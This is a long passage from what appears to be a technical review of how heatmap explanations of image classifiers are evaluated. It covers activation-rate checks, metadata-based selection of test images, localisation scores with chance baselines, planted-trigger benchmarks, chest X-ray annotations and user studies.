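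In the selection step, they compare a unit's activation at the 99th percentile of the pool with its median activation. If the ratio is above 10, they count the unit as having a clear preference and keep its top 20 images. They crop these images to the most active region and group similar crops, since a unit may respond to several things. For each group, a model that matches pictures with text picks the two best-fitting concepts from a list as the hypotheses.

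To verify a hypothesis, an image generator draws pictures of the concept, and the researchers calculate the activation rate:

AR = (number of generated images with activation above T) / (number of generated images)

The threshold T is the activation that only 1% of the images in the original pool exceed. For one unit, the top images suggested both "small round beards" and "curly dense coat". The activation rate, the share of test images that exceed T, was 0.26 for the beards and 0.98 for the coat, so the beards probably appeared among the top images only because of what the pool happened to contain.

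Ji and colleagues report an average activation rate of 86% for a ResNet-50, against 58% for the best rival method, but they calculate the 86% after discarding every hypothesis that scored below the initial average. For example, four hypotheses with rates of 20, 40, 80 and 100% average 60%, and dropping the lower two raises this to 90% without improving any description. Without this verification step, their method scored 73%, which is a fairer figure to compare with 58%. Selecting units with a clear preference may still account for some of the remaining difference.

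A high activation rate doesn't show that a description is complete. If a unit responds to any curly fur, the label "poodle" could score 100%. Generated pictures of a curly coat will often include a dog's face too, and the unit may be responding to the face. SAIA's images without the attribute are a partial safeguard because they show whether the response falls when the attribute is missing.

The generator has its own image pool, the pictures it was trained on. When Ji and colleagues explained a network trained on satellite images, the average activation rate was 75%, compared with 84% for a scene classifier. The generated pictures differed visibly from real aerial views in perspective and texture. For a specialised model like this, a low rate may mean either that the hypothesis is wrong or that the generator cannot draw the concept as it appears in the model's usual images.

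## Choosing test images by labels, captions and bounding boxes

Most studies test explanations on existing photographs, although generated pictures can fill gaps in an image pool. To avoid choosing photographs by taste, a researcher can write a rule based on image metadata, which commonly includes class labels, captions and bounding boxes (rectangles that annotators have drawn around objects). A program applies the rule to the whole pool, and nobody looks at a heatmap until the test images are fixed.

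### The 30% rule

Im, Andreas and Zhou (2023), in *Evaluating the Utility of Model Explanations for Model Development*, describe such a rule. They wanted to know whether heatmaps help people who develop models. Their photographs came from Visual Genome, a collection in which people have named, boxed and described the objects in everyday scenes, and their classifiers had to detect whether a picture contained a bus or a train. The researchers set two conditions:

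- If a picture was supposed to contain an object, the width and height of the object's bounding box each had to be at least 30% of the image's.
- If a picture was not supposed to contain an object, neither its labels nor its caption could mention it.

The first condition ensures that people can see the object clearly. The second uses the caption to help catch objects that annotators left unlabelled.

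Of the 800 test images, 200 had a bus or train, 200 had a car, van or truck instead, and 400 had no vehicle. Forty-three people with some machine-learning experience took part, and the researchers excluded one who had misunderstood the instructions. Each person did two tasks, with 32 examples to learn from before each.

In the first task, participants compared two classifiers. One was trained on correct labels and the other on a set in which cars, vans and trucks had the label for buses and trains. Participants answered 12 questions about which classifier was more likely to be right about a particular picture, and three about which one a company should deploy. In the second task, they judged, for each of 12 pictures, whether blurring a region would change a classifier's prediction.

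One group saw no heatmaps. The other groups saw heatmaps either with the examples only or throughout the task. These came from SmoothGrad, Grad-CAM or an "oracle", an artificial method the researchers designed to point to the right answer.

| Heatmaps shown | Correct answers, comparing classifiers | Correct answers, effect of blurring |
|---|---|---|
| None | 67.8% | 56.9% |
| SmoothGrad, examples only | 80.0% | 65.3% |
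| Grad-CAM, examples only | 68.6% | 63.1% |
| Oracle, examples only | 72.2% | 54.2% |
| SmoothGrad, throughout | 48.9% | 63.3% |
| Grad-CAM, throughout | 66.7% | 58.3% |
| Oracle, throughout | 75.6% | 68.1% |

No group differed significantly from the group without heatmaps after the researchers corrected for six comparisons. The result closest to significance was a harmful effect of SmoothGrad throughout the first task (p = .010, against a corrected threshold of .0083).

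With about six people per group, the study could detect only very large effects. Six people answering 15 questions each give 90 answers per group, so the difference between two groups has a standard error of about 7 points even if answers vary only by chance. A difference would have to be roughly 18 points to reach the corrected threshold, so the study would usually have missed a true gain of 10 points.

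The participants' written descriptions also gave mixed results. Of those who saw oracle heatmaps, 42% noticed how one classifier behaved on cars and other vehicles, compared with 17% of those without heatmaps. In the blurring task, the simplest pattern was that a prediction of "no bus or train" did not change. Five out of six people without heatmaps described this pattern, compared with one in eight of those with SmoothGrad or Grad-CAM.

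The rule covered only the images, and Im and colleagues chose the heatmap methods by how the maps looked. Of seven methods, they kept SmoothGrad and Grad-CAM because these gave the simplest maps that also focused on vehicles. That choice should have favoured the heatmaps, so it can't explain why they showed no clear benefit.

### What the rule leaves out

A box at the limit spans 30% of the image's width and 30% of its height, so it covers 9% of the image. In a 500 × 400 pixel photograph, the box is 150 × 120 pixels, and the object usually fills only part of it. The findings therefore hold for large, clearly visible objects.

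This restriction matters particularly for Grad-CAM because it excludes the pictures on which the method's coarse grid is the greatest handicap. The classifiers were ResNet18 networks, whose last layer has a grid of 7 × 7 cells at the usual input size. The smallest box allowed spans about two cells in each direction. A bus a tenth as wide as the picture would be narrower than one cell, so Grad-CAM could not outline it.

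The rule also excludes some big objects, because it sets a minimum for each side of the box instead of for its area. A train that spans the full width of the image and a quarter of its height has a box covering 25% of the image, but it fails. A bus whose box is 30% of the image's width and 30% of its height passes, though the box covers only 9% of the image. This is a problem for a study of trains, and a minimum area would avoid it.

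The boxes have no upper size limit, which affects the blurring task. The blurred region was 60% as wide and 60% as high as the picture, in a random position. If it always lay wholly inside the picture, it would completely cover a centred box at the 30% minimum 56% of the time, but it could never completely cover a bus that spanned 70% of the picture. The task therefore differs for mid-sized and very large vehicles, and an average over both depends on how many of each the pool contains.

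All these restrictions follow from a rule published in one sentence, so a reader can work out which pictures it excluded, and another researcher can apply it to the same pool and get the same candidates. A researcher who drops pictures because the heatmap "didn't come out" leaves no such record.

### A procedure for drawing test images

The same approach works for other studies:

1. **Fix the pool.** Name the collection, its version and the part used, such as the validation set.
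2. **Write the filters.** Use only fields that someone recorded before anyone computed an explanation.
3. **Stratify.** Divide the eligible images into groups, called strata, by class, object size, background and whether the model's prediction is correct. Correctness isn't metadata, but the researcher can record it before making any heatmaps. Include a quota of wrong predictions, as HIVE did.
4. **Draw at random with a recorded seed.** A seed is the number that starts a random-number generator, so anyone with the same seed and the same program can repeat the draw.
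5. **Report every exclusion.** Give the number of images that each filter removed, and list any image dropped later with the reason.

The researcher must also choose the random seed in advance. Suppose heatmaps pass some test on half the images in a pool. If she draws 20 images with each of ten seeds and keeps the draw with the highest pass rate, that rate will average about 67%.

In an invented example, a researcher starts with 2,060 photographs labeled "bus". She excludes the 60 that have no bounding box and calls a bus large if its box covers at least 9% of the image. She then draws 25 images of large buses and 25 of smaller ones. A heatmap passes her faithfulness test if blurring its highest-rated patches halves the class score.

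| Bus | Prediction | Images in pool | Images drawn | Heatmaps that pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large | Correct | 900 | 25 | 20 (80%) |
| Large | Wrong | 100 | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| Small | Correct | 600 | 25 | 10 (40%) |
| Small | Wrong | 400 | 25 | 5 (20%) |

Of the 100 heatmaps, 45 pass. But 45% is not the estimate for the pool, because the draw contains far too many wrong predictions on large buses. To correct for this, she weights each stratum's pass rate p_h by its share of the pool:

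p = Σ_h (N_h / N) · p_h = 0.45 × 0.8 + 0.05 × 0.4 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.54

If she had allowed only large buses, the same calculation would have given 76%. Both figures are correct for the images they describe, so a paper that reports 76% has to state the size limit next to it.

Strata multiply quickly. Ten classes, three sizes, four backgrounds and two outcomes make 240 groups, some of which may be empty. A researcher with a small budget should stratify by the one or two properties most likely to affect the result and leave the rest to the random draw. (How many images a study needs is a question for a later section, as is scoring heatmaps with the same bounding boxes.)

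### Faults in the metadata

Errors in labels lead to errors in the images chosen by them. *RePOPE* (Neuhaus and Hein, 2025) rechecked labels from COCO, a collection whose annotators were supposed to mark every instance of 80 kinds of object. It covered 500 images used in POPE, a benchmark that tests whether vision-language models (models that handle both pictures and text) can tell if an object is present. Among labels marking an object as present, 9.3% were wrong and 13.8% ambiguous, compared with 1.7% and 4.3% among labels marking an object as absent. After the correction, the model that had ranked first of 17 fell to tenth.

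Label errors concentrate in the stratum of wrong predictions, so even an error rate of 1.7% can matter. Suppose 17 of 1,000 photographs labelled as having no bus do contain one. If a classifier finds 15 of these buses and wrongly reports a bus in 20 of the other photographs, 15 of its 35 apparent errors are correct predictions. *DASH* (2025), which also studies reports of absent objects, found substantial label noise among the remaining false positives on POPE. A person should therefore check the labels in this stratum before seeing any heatmaps.

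The caption check in the 30% rule helps less than an independent check would. COCO's annotators tended to miss people in the background or behind glass, and chairs hidden behind a tennis player, and someone writing a caption would probably leave out the same things. If labels and captions each missed 10% of buses, 1% would escape both if the misses were independent, and more if they tended to miss the same buses.

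Annotators' expectations can also affect labels. Some pictures that Neuhaus and Hein corrected had the label "laptop" but showed only a keyboard and a mouse, and COCO is inconsistent about whether a teddy bear is a "bear". People who look for a model's weaknesses by hand have a similar bias. According to *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision-Language Models using RL* (Jain, Yang and colleagues, 2026), they tend to overlook subtle details in favour of salient objects.

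Researchers can also introduce bias by adjusting a filter after seeing results. In the invented example, changing the size limit moves the pass rate from 54% to 76%, and "we required clear visibility" would sound like a reasonable justification for either limit. Im and colleagues do not explain why they chose 30% instead of 20% or 40%. Researchers can remove doubt about such a choice by publishing the filter in advance or reporting the result for several limits.

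Finally, nobody can filter by an attribute that nobody recorded. In skin-cancer datasets, plasters appear mostly next to harmless lesions, so a model can learn to treat a plaster as a sign of good health. Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025), in *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, create the missing labels partly automatically. They start with a few pictures known to contain the plaster and find a direction h in one of the model's layers that distinguishes them from the others, as TCAV does for concepts. Every other image x, with activations a(x), then gets the score

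s = h · a(x)

People inspect the highest-scoring images, correct the labels, compute a new direction and repeat. This saves much of the labelling work, but someone first has to notice that plasters might matter. Because the scores come from the model under test, people may also miss plasters that the model represents only weakly.

### Grouping images without metadata

Researchers can also let a program group the images for people to interpret, as SpRAy does. Xuan, Ono and colleagues (2024), in *AttributionScanner*, do this with Grad-CAM. At each position (i, j) of a layer's grid, the network has a list of feature values F_ij. The program averages these lists using the Grad-CAM weights W_ij, which add up to 1:

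F_W = Σ_ij W_ij · F_ij

Each image's description mainly covers the region that Grad-CAM highlights. The program reduces these descriptions to two dimensions and clusters them, increasing the number of clusters until the images in each are similar enough. It then generates a synthetic picture to summarise each cluster. When a user marks a cluster as relying on the wrong feature, the program estimates which other clusters have the same problem.

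Xuan and colleagues tried this on a classifier that recognised grey hair in 202,599 photographs of celebrities. The classifier was 98% accurate, but in some of the 50 groups the heatmaps highlighted the mouth or the background, and other groups had wrong labels. They also tested a classifier that separated waterbirds from landbirds, trained on pictures in which 95% of each kind appeared against the matching background. Users found groups in which it seemed to rely on the background. After the researchers added noise to the suspect regions and retrained the model, its accuracy rose from 85.7% to 90.4%.

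The improvement suggests that the groups were useful, but this is a weak test of discovery because the users already knew that the bird classifier was probably biased by backgrounds and only pretended not to know. All ten experts who tried the system said they were confident in what they had found, but confidence did not predict accuracy in the caption experiment described earlier. Xuan and colleagues acknowledge the risk of depending on Grad-CAM and rely on human checks to reduce it. A study that evaluates Grad-CAM also can't use these groups as neutral strata for choosing test images, because Grad-CAM helped to create them.

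Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, measured how often people draw correct conclusions from groups of images selected by a program. They tested Domino and PlaneSpot, two programs similar to AttributionScanner that look for groups of images with many errors. Fifteen computer-science students looked at groups of 20 photographs from COCO and described where the model did badly, for example on broccoli on pizza. The researchers then looked for other images that fitted each description. They counted a description as correct if the model's accuracy on those images was at least 20 percentage points below its accuracy for the whole class.

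Johnson and colleagues found enough images to check 136 of the 180 descriptions, and 51% were correct. The rate was 73% for Domino, 49% for PlaneSpot and 35% for random sets of errors, and only Domino's advantage over the random sets was statistically significant. Descriptions that fitted more of the pictures in a group were no more likely to be correct. They suggest this is because the programs look for errors, so they may pick out, for example, the failures on broccoli pizza and leave out the successes. The three students who saw each group all agreed on what it showed in only a quarter of cases.

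A group is therefore a source of hypotheses, which need testing on new images. The program in *GH-ESD* (2025) includes such a test. It proposes a type of failure, then checks statistically whether errors follow that pattern.

### Screening with vision-language models

Vision-language models can supply missing metadata for far more images than people could label. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Alblas, Liezenga and colleagues, 2026) uses one model to turn each image into a list of numbers, called an embedding, and another, GPT-5 mini, to describe groups of similar images in five words. The largest object tends to dominate an embedding, so the researchers subtract the average for the object's class to bring out the surroundings. The method could provide the background labels that stratification needs. On dog pictures, it picked out images to which the researchers had added disturbances such as snow or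 blur. On military vehicles, which vary less in their surroundings and are rarer in the models' training data, it gave different groups overlapping descriptions. Alblas and colleagues conclude that the method is not ready to run without people.

Searching for images that lack an object is harder than searching for images that contain one. CLIP, a widely used model that scores how well a picture matches a text, often ignores the word "no", so a search for "no bus" may return images of buses. *Negation Through Affirmation* (Pokhrel, Anvekar and Sheshappanavar, 2026) reports that CLIP chose the right caption from four 69.1% of the time when that caption described what was present, but only 6.8% of the time when it mentioned only what was absent. Guessing would be right 25% of the time.

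Other vision-language models also handle negation poorly. Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation*, found that models often performed at chance level on 79,000 examples with negation, and *NegVQA* (2025) reports significant limitations in all 20 models it covers. To find images without an object, researchers can search for the object and reject the images that match. Pokhrel and colleagues used a method based on this approach, with a different version of CLIP, and raised accuracy on the same kind of test from 24.8% to 82.4%.

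Rejecting matches can also introduce bias. *DASH* studies how vision-language models report objects that aren't there when the picture contains things that usually accompany them. Such a model might wrongly report a bus at an empty bus stop and remove the picture from the bus-free group. But a researcher needs that picture to test whether the classifier relies on bus stops.

Some pipelines also use the model to evaluate the heatmaps. In *A Novel Framework for Automated Explain Vision Model Using Vision-Language Models*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2025) black out everything a heatmap does not highlight and give the rest to a vision-language model, along with the classifier's prediction. The model describes what is visible and scores from 0 to 5 how well it supports the prediction. On 200 images, its scores correlated with the researchers' own at 0.50 to 0.54, depending on the model, while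 the researchers' scores correlated with each other at 0.71. The researchers accepted 79% to 86% of the written outputs. Changing how the images were blacked out raised one correlation to 0.64, but the researchers found that setting by trying several on the same images, so the figure is probably too high. The two models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 1.5 Flash, are now old, and scores from newer ones may be closer to people's.

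Closer agreement would not solve the main problem, because the score measures coherence and not faithfulness, however many heatmaps the model processes.

Using such a model only to screen images is safer, since a person can check its answers against the pictures. Johnson and colleagues used CLIP to find candidates for each description, then confirmed up to 40 by hand. For a large screened set, the researcher can check a random sample and report the error rate. If she checks 100 images and finds no mistakes, the true rate could be as high as 3%.

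## Scoring explanations against the location of the object

A researcher can use the same bounding box to select a photograph and to score its heatmap. If an annotator has recorded where the bus is, a program can calculate how much of the heatmap falls on it. This number is called a localisation score. The program applies the same rule to every image, and nobody has to judge whether a highlighted area is close enough to a wheel. Some scores use a box, and others use an object mask, which follows the object's exact outline.

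### Six scores for sixteen pixels

The table shows an invented heatmap of 4 × 4 pixels. Each number is a pixel's attribution, and the four bold pixels make up the object mask.

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| B | 1 | **9** | **7** | 2 |
| C | 0 | **6** | **3** | 8 |
| D | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

The simplest score is the pointing game, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Top-down Neural Attention by Excitation Backprop*. A heatmap scores a hit if its highest pixel lies on the object and a miss if it does not. A method's accuracy over a set of images is

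hits / (hits + misses)

Here the highest value is 9, which lies in the mask, so this heatmap is a hit. The other fifteen pixels make no difference.

Arras, Osman and Samek (2020), in *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI*, propose two scores that use more of the heatmap. For Relevance Rank Accuracy, let G be the mask and K the number of pixels in it. The score is the share of the K highest-ranked pixels that lie inside the mask:

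Rank accuracy = |top K ∩ G| / K

The vertical bars mean "the number of pixels in". In the example, K is 4 and the four highest values are 9, 8, 7 and 6. All but the 8 lie in the mask, so the rank accuracy is 3/4, or 75%.

Relevance Mass Accuracy adds up the attributions R inside the mask and divides by the total for the image:

Mass accuracy = Σ (p in G) R_p / Σ (all p) R_p = 25/40 = 62.5%

A few extreme pixels can change this score a lot. If the 8 were an 80, mass accuracy would drop to 22% and the pointing game would record a miss, but rank accuracy would stay at 75%.

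The other three scores compare two sets of pixels, so the researcher first has to choose a threshold above which a pixel counts as marked. Boggust, Hoover and colleagues (2022), in *Shared Interest*, write S for the marked pixels and define

IoU = |G ∩ S| / |G ∪ S|

Ground Truth Coverage (GTC) = |G ∩ S| / |G|

Saliency Coverage (SC) = |G ∩ S| / |S|

IoU stands for intersection over union, and it reaches 1 only if the marked pixels and the mask coincide. GTC is the share of the object that the heatmap marks, while SC is the share of the marked pixels that lie on the object. For gradient maps, Boggust and colleagues mark every pixel more than one standard deviation above the mean. In the example the mean is 2.5 and the standard deviation 3.0, which puts the threshold at 5.5. Other thresholds give quite different results:

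| Threshold | Pixels marked | IoU | GTC | SC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | 6 | 0.67 | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Above 5.5 | 4 | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Above 8 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |

A researcher who sets the threshold after seeing the scores can therefore report either perfect GTC or perfect SC for the same heatmap.

### Chance levels

A score of 75% means little until we know what a heatmap without any information would get. Suppose a heatmap ranks the N pixels of an image at random. Each of its K highest-ranked pixels then has a probability of K/N of lying in the mask, so on average K × K/N of them do. Dividing by K gives the expected rank accuracy:

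(K × K/N) / K = K/N

The chance level is the mask's share of the image, K/N, which is 4/16 or 25% in the example. A random pixel also has probability K/N of scoring a hit in the pointing game, and a uniform heatmap has a mass accuracy of K/N.

Scores for large and small objects are therefore not directly comparable. Suppose a heatmap reaches a rank accuracy of 60% on a bus that fills half the photograph, and another reaches 30% on a bird that fills a twentieth of it. To compare them, a researcher can subtract the chance level and divide by the largest possible gain:

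(score − K/N) / (1 − K/N)

The bus gets 0.20 and the bird 0.26, so the heatmap with the lower raw score did slightly better.

The set-based scores need more care because their chance levels differ. Chance is K/N for SC, but for GTC it is the share of the image that the heatmap marks, so a heatmap that marks everything gets a perfect 1. If four pixels in the example were marked at random, IoU would average about 16%.

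Scores also depend on the type of annotation. A box usually covers more pixels than a mask, which raises the chance level and gives a heatmap credit for marking, say, the branch beside a bird. Some versions of the pointing game also accept a point up to 15 pixels outside the object. For a 60 × 60 pixel object in a 224 × 224 pixel image, this margin raises the chance level from 7% to about 16%.

Randomly ranked pixels are also a weak baseline, because real heatmaps are usually smooth and photographers usually put the object near the middle. A method that marks a 2 × 2 block at random has nine possible positions in the example image, and the central one coincides with the mask. Its average rank accuracy is 44%, compared with K/N = 25% for randomly ranked pixels, although the block's position carries no information. Arras and colleagues note that always pointing at the centre of the image already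 does well in the pointing game. A fair comparison on photographs therefore needs two baselines, an edge detector and either a centre point or a central blob.

### Sorting a whole dataset

Boggust and colleagues use localisation scores to find revealing images rather than to rank methods. Their procedure, Shared Interest, computes IoU, GTC and SC for every annotated image, then sorts and filters the whole dataset by these scores and by whether the prediction was correct. An analyst can, for example, list all correct predictions for which the heatmap hardly touches the object, without having to suspect a particular shortcut or come across it by luck.

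They found eight recurring patterns:

| Agreement with the annotation | Correct prediction | Wrong prediction |
|---|---|---|
| High IoU | Human aligned | Confuser |
| High SC, low GTC | Sufficient subset | Insufficient subset |
| High GTC, low SC | Context dependent | Context confusion |
| Low IoU | Sufficient context | Distractor |

Most of their image examples come from an ImageNet classifier. They explained it with LIME, a method that hides different combinations of image regions and fits a weighted sum to the resulting scores. In a "sufficient subset" example, the heatmap for a tractor mainly highlighted a tyre. In a "sufficient context" example, it highlighted a helmet when the network correctly predicted a snowmobile. A "confuser" was a picture labelled "moped" that the network classified as a motor scooter, an error that has more to do with the labels than with the network. A "distractor"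 was another moped, which the network classified as a church because there was a church in the background.

A 30-minute session with a dermatologist tested whether this sorting helps someone judge a model. The model was a network that classified skin lesions as malignant or benign, and an outline of each lesion served as the mask. The dermatologist liked the "human aligned" cases and was intrigued by the "context dependent" ones, since cancer cells can extend beyond the visible edge of a lesion. But the "sufficient context" group contained many pictures in which the network had correctly called a lesion benign while the heatmap marked an artefact outside the lesion. In this dataset, these artefacts appeared only with benign lesions. The dermatologist said, "I would discard the model."

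A random handful of heatmaps might have included one such picture, which the dermatologist was willing to tolerate. The dermatologist lost trust in the model because there were so many. Sorting can also expose annotation errors. A researcher who tried the procedure on beer reviews, with highlighted words instead of pixels, found incorrectly annotated reviews that an earlier manual analysis had missed.

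The procedure has several weaknesses:

- **It needs annotations.** Most data outside research collections has none.
- **It depends on the heatmaps.** If LIME misrepresents the network, so do the groups. To confirm that the network relied on the artefacts, someone would have to remove them and check the predictions, as Lapuschkin and colleagues did with the photographer's tag.
- **The patterns overlap.** If a heatmap marks a tenth of a dog and nothing else, SC is 1 but IoU is only 0.1. A correct prediction then fits both "sufficient subset" and "sufficient context", although the heatmap marks no context at all.
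- **The scores are comparable only within one method.** Boggust and colleagues found that methods that mark continuous regions often score higher than those that mark scattered pixels.

### A faithful heatmap can miss the object

All these scores are higher when a heatmap marks the object. They therefore measure coherence, or agreement with what people expect, and they measure faithfulness only if the model uses the object.

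Zhang and colleagues show a family photograph in which the heatmap for "father" falls mostly on the child. They suggest that the classifier's score for "father" depends on the presence of a child. If so, the heatmap is faithful and informative, but the pointing game would count it as a miss if the box were drawn around the man. The heatmap that exposed the photographer's tag on the horse pictures would also have scored close to zero against a mask of the horse.

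The opposite error, giving a high score to a wrong explanation, is more dangerous. For the imaginary classifier that recognises boats by the water, a heatmap that marks the hull would score very well and hide the classifier's flaw.

Annotators also mark what the label refers to, which may differ from what a person needs to see to recognise it. Boggust and colleagues give the example of a hockey puck, which may look like only a round black object without the rink or a player. A dog is recognisable from its face, so a heatmap that leaves out the body may be sensible. IoU penalises that heatmap, as well as one that highlights the puck's surroundings. Rank accuracy and mass accuracy penalise partial coverage less, but they still penalise attribution outside the mask.

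### Rendered scenes with an uninformative background

Arras and colleagues tried to make the object's location a valid target for scoring explanations by building images whose background cannot help the network answer. Their 10,000 computer-generated scenes each contain 3 to 10 simple shapes on the same plain grey surface. The network receives a scene and a question, such as what material the small cyan sphere is made of. The program that created the scene also supplies an exact mask of the sphere.

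A question also makes the test more selective. Different questions about one scene call for different heatmaps, whereas a method that traces outlines would mark all the shapes every time. The network answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly. Using only correct answers, the researchers obtained these average mass accuracies:

| Method | All target objects | Large target objects |
|---|---|---|
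| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.80 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.76 |
| Guided Grad-CAM | 0.58 | 0.83 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.82 |
| Gradient × input | 0.43 | 0.77 |

Grad-CAM did much worse than any of these. Guided backpropagation did better than the plain gradient, although it had failed the weight-randomisation test that the gradient passed. Guided backpropagation placed 58% of its attribution on the right object. It could hardly have done so by tracing outlines, because the scene contained so many other shapes, so its heatmaps must depend on the question in this network. Part of the improvement on large objects comes from the higher chance level.

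The network could still use neighbouring shapes to answer a question. To check for this, the researchers looked separately at questions about colour, since an object's colour is visible only on the object. For the three best methods, the scores rose by no more than 0.02. This small rise supports treating the target object as the correct region for a heatmap to highlight, although the check relies on the same heatmaps that the benchmark is meant to test.

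Tuning also inflated the scores. The researchers tried several settings for each method and ten ways of combining the three colour channels, then reported whichever gave the best score on the same images. Integrated Gradients scored 0.27 when its series of images started from black, as in its inventors' work, but 0.71 when it started from the average colour of the training scenes. SmoothGrad would have scored at least 0.10 lower with the settings its inventors recommended. Someone explaining an ordinary photograph has no mask to tune against, so they cannot expect these scores. Samek is also one of the inventors of LRP, the winning method.

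### Planted triggers

Researchers can also establish the correct explanation by building the cause into the network themselves. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023) did this in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* with trojans, which are deliberately planted links between a trigger and a wrong answer. They pasted a 64 × 64 pixel picture into one in 3,000 of the 224 × 224 pixel training images and changed the label, so that a smiley, for example, made the network answer "bullfrog". They blurred the picture's edges to keep the network from learning the sharp border instead.

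On new images, the four planted patches produced the intended wrong answer 92% to 98% of the time, though two of them worked only on images of one particular class. A planted patch is much better evidence than an object's label, because adding the patch changes the prediction. It is also a useful test for people looking for faults, since a heatmap that fails to mark the smiley patch would not help an engineer understand the error.

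Casper and colleagues then tested 16 heatmap methods on 100 images with patches, using two networks. They correlated each heatmap with a mask that was 1 on the patch and 0 elsewhere. Only occlusion, which covers one region of the image at a time and records how the class score changes, consistently beat an edge detector. Five other methods, including the plain gradient and LIME, did modestly better than the edge detector on average. The researchers warn that occlusion may do worse with other faults, since it struggles with very small features, large features and combinations of features.

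An earlier analysis of the experiment gave a more striking result: all but one of the 16 methods usually did worse than a blank map, which has the value 0 everywhere. But that analysis used the average absolute difference between the heatmap and the mask, which favours blank maps. The patch covers only 8.2% of the image, so a blank map is wrong by 1 on 8.2% of the pixels and exactly right on the rest, and its average error is 0.082. Now take a heatmap with the value 0.5 on the patch and 0.1 everywhere else. It identifies the patch perfectly, but its average error is

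0.082 × 0.5 + 0.918 × 0.1 = 0.133

so it loses to the blank map. Its rank accuracy is 100% and its correlation with the mask is 1. On the other hand, a map with a single correct pixel and zeros elsewhere would beat the blank map by a hair. The blank-map result therefore says very little about whether the heatmaps contain useful information. The published version uses correlation, which has no value for a blank map because all its pixels are equal, and its comparison with the edge detector is the one to rely on.

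Correlation with the full mask has its own bias. The experiment shows that the patch causes the wrong answer, but not that every pixel of the patch contributes to it. If the network recognises the smiley by its mouth, a faithful heatmap may mark only a quarter of the patch, and its correlation would then be about 0.48 even with no mistakes outside the patch.

### Chest X-rays and radiologists

A human benchmark can give a score a realistic ceiling, just as a chance level gives it a floor. CheXlocalize, a collection of chest X-rays with outlined findings, includes such a benchmark. Two radiologists drew the reference outlines for ten kinds of finding, such as an enlarged heart or a collapsed lung. Three others independently outlined the same X-rays, so the researchers could score people and heatmaps the same way.

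The team that built the collection tested seven heatmap methods. Grad-CAM generally did best, but its average IoU was 24% lower than the radiologists' and its pointing-game accuracy was 29% lower. The gap in IoU varied widely, from 76% lower than the radiologists' for lung lesions to more than twice their score for consolidation (lung tissue filled with fluid or other material). The radiologists' best IoU was 0.72, for the enlarged heart, so an IoU of 1 is not a realistic target when experts disagree about where a finding ends.

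Grad-CAM could locate a finding poorly even when the networks detected it accurately. The networks detected support devices, such as tubes and pacemakers, with an AUROC of 0.97, but Grad-CAM's IoU for them was 0.16 and its highest-valued pixel fell on the device only 36% of the time. Scores were generally lower for small findings and for long, thin ones. One likely reason is Grad-CAM's coarse grid, in which each cell is more than 140 pixels across on a typical X-ray. The chance level is also lower for small findings.

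The benchmark paper acknowledges that when a heatmap highlights the wrong place, its test cannot show whether the network or the heatmap is at fault. For example, a network might recognise a patient with a chest tube by something else that usually accompanies one. Grad-CAM did well here but poorly on the rendered scenes, so a ranking of methods from one kind of image and network does not carry over to another.

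CheXlocalize remains in use. *MedicalPatchNet* uses its masks to compare explanations from a network that scores an X-ray patch by patch against those that Grad-CAM and two related methods produce for a conventional network. Both networks were trained only on labels, not on the masks.

Where masks are missing, researchers often judge heatmaps by eye. For *PulmoX-Net*, a network that sorts chest X-rays into nine categories, clinicians reviewed 100 heatmaps. They judged that 93% focused fully or partly on the lungs or chest and that 95% at least partly matched the expected location of the abnormality. But all 100 came from correct predictions, and a chest X-ray shows mostly chest, so a random blob would often land there too. Without masks, there is also no way to calculate how often a partial match would occur by chance. *An Explainable Deep Learning Framework for Musculoskeletal Abnormality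 Detection* also had no expert annotations, so it gives no localisation score, and it warns that a plausible location does not show that the model relies on clinically meaningful features.

### Location and usefulness to people

A heatmap with a good localisation score might be useful even if its faithfulness is uncertain. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021) tested this with 320 laypeople in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*. (This is a different team from the Nguyen and colleagues who had vision-language models score heatmaps.) Participants saw a photograph with a classifier's prediction and confidence, and decided whether the prediction was right. Some also saw a heatmap from either Grad-CAM or extremal perturbation, which searches for the small region that best preserves the class score.

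One group saw heatmaps from a program that marks the most conspicuous object in a picture and has no access to the classifier. This group was right 72.1% of the time on ImageNet photographs, including some altered to fool the classifier, compared with 72.6% for the Grad-CAM group and 72.4% for the group without heatmaps. People who saw the three most similar training pictures from the predicted class did best, at 76.1%. Heatmaps that only located the object were therefore about as useful as those from Grad-CAM.

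The researchers then compared people's accuracy on individual images with three localisation scores: the pointing game, IoU, and a pass-or-fail version of IoU that requires an overlap above 0.5 between boxes. For Grad-CAM on ImageNet, the correlations were 0.15 to 0.22. For extremal perturbation, and for both methods on pictures of dog breeds, they ranged from −0.12 to 0.07. At a correlation of 0.22, the score accounts for about 5% of the variation in people's accuracy.

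This is good evidence against a strong link, but it has two weaknesses. One is that very few people judged each picture. For each method, roughly 30 people judged 30 pictures each, which gives about 900 answers for 450 pictures, or two per picture. A picture's measured accuracy can therefore be only 0, 50 or 100%, and this much noise pulls any correlation towards zero.

The other weakness is that Nguyen and colleagues used only the 150 correctly classified pictures in each collection, because the annotated box marks the true class, not the wrongly predicted one. For these pictures the right answer is always "yes", so people's accuracy is the rate at which they accepted the prediction. The correlations therefore indicate whether a well-placed heatmap makes people more willing to accept the prediction, not whether it helps them notice mistakes.

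Results on lung scans look more encouraging. *Explainable active reinforcement deep learning improves lung cancer detection from CT images* reports an average IoU of 0.72 between Grad-CAM heatmaps and radiologists' outlines of the lesions, and a pointing-game accuracy of 0.91. With the heatmaps, three radiologists raised their accuracy on 912 images from 96.7% to 99.9% and read about 25% faster. However, they always assessed each scan first without the heatmap and then with it, so part of the gain may come from seeing the scan twice. Assessing half the scans in the opposite order, or adding a second reading without heatmaps, would have separated the two effects.

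## Whether larger models give better explanations

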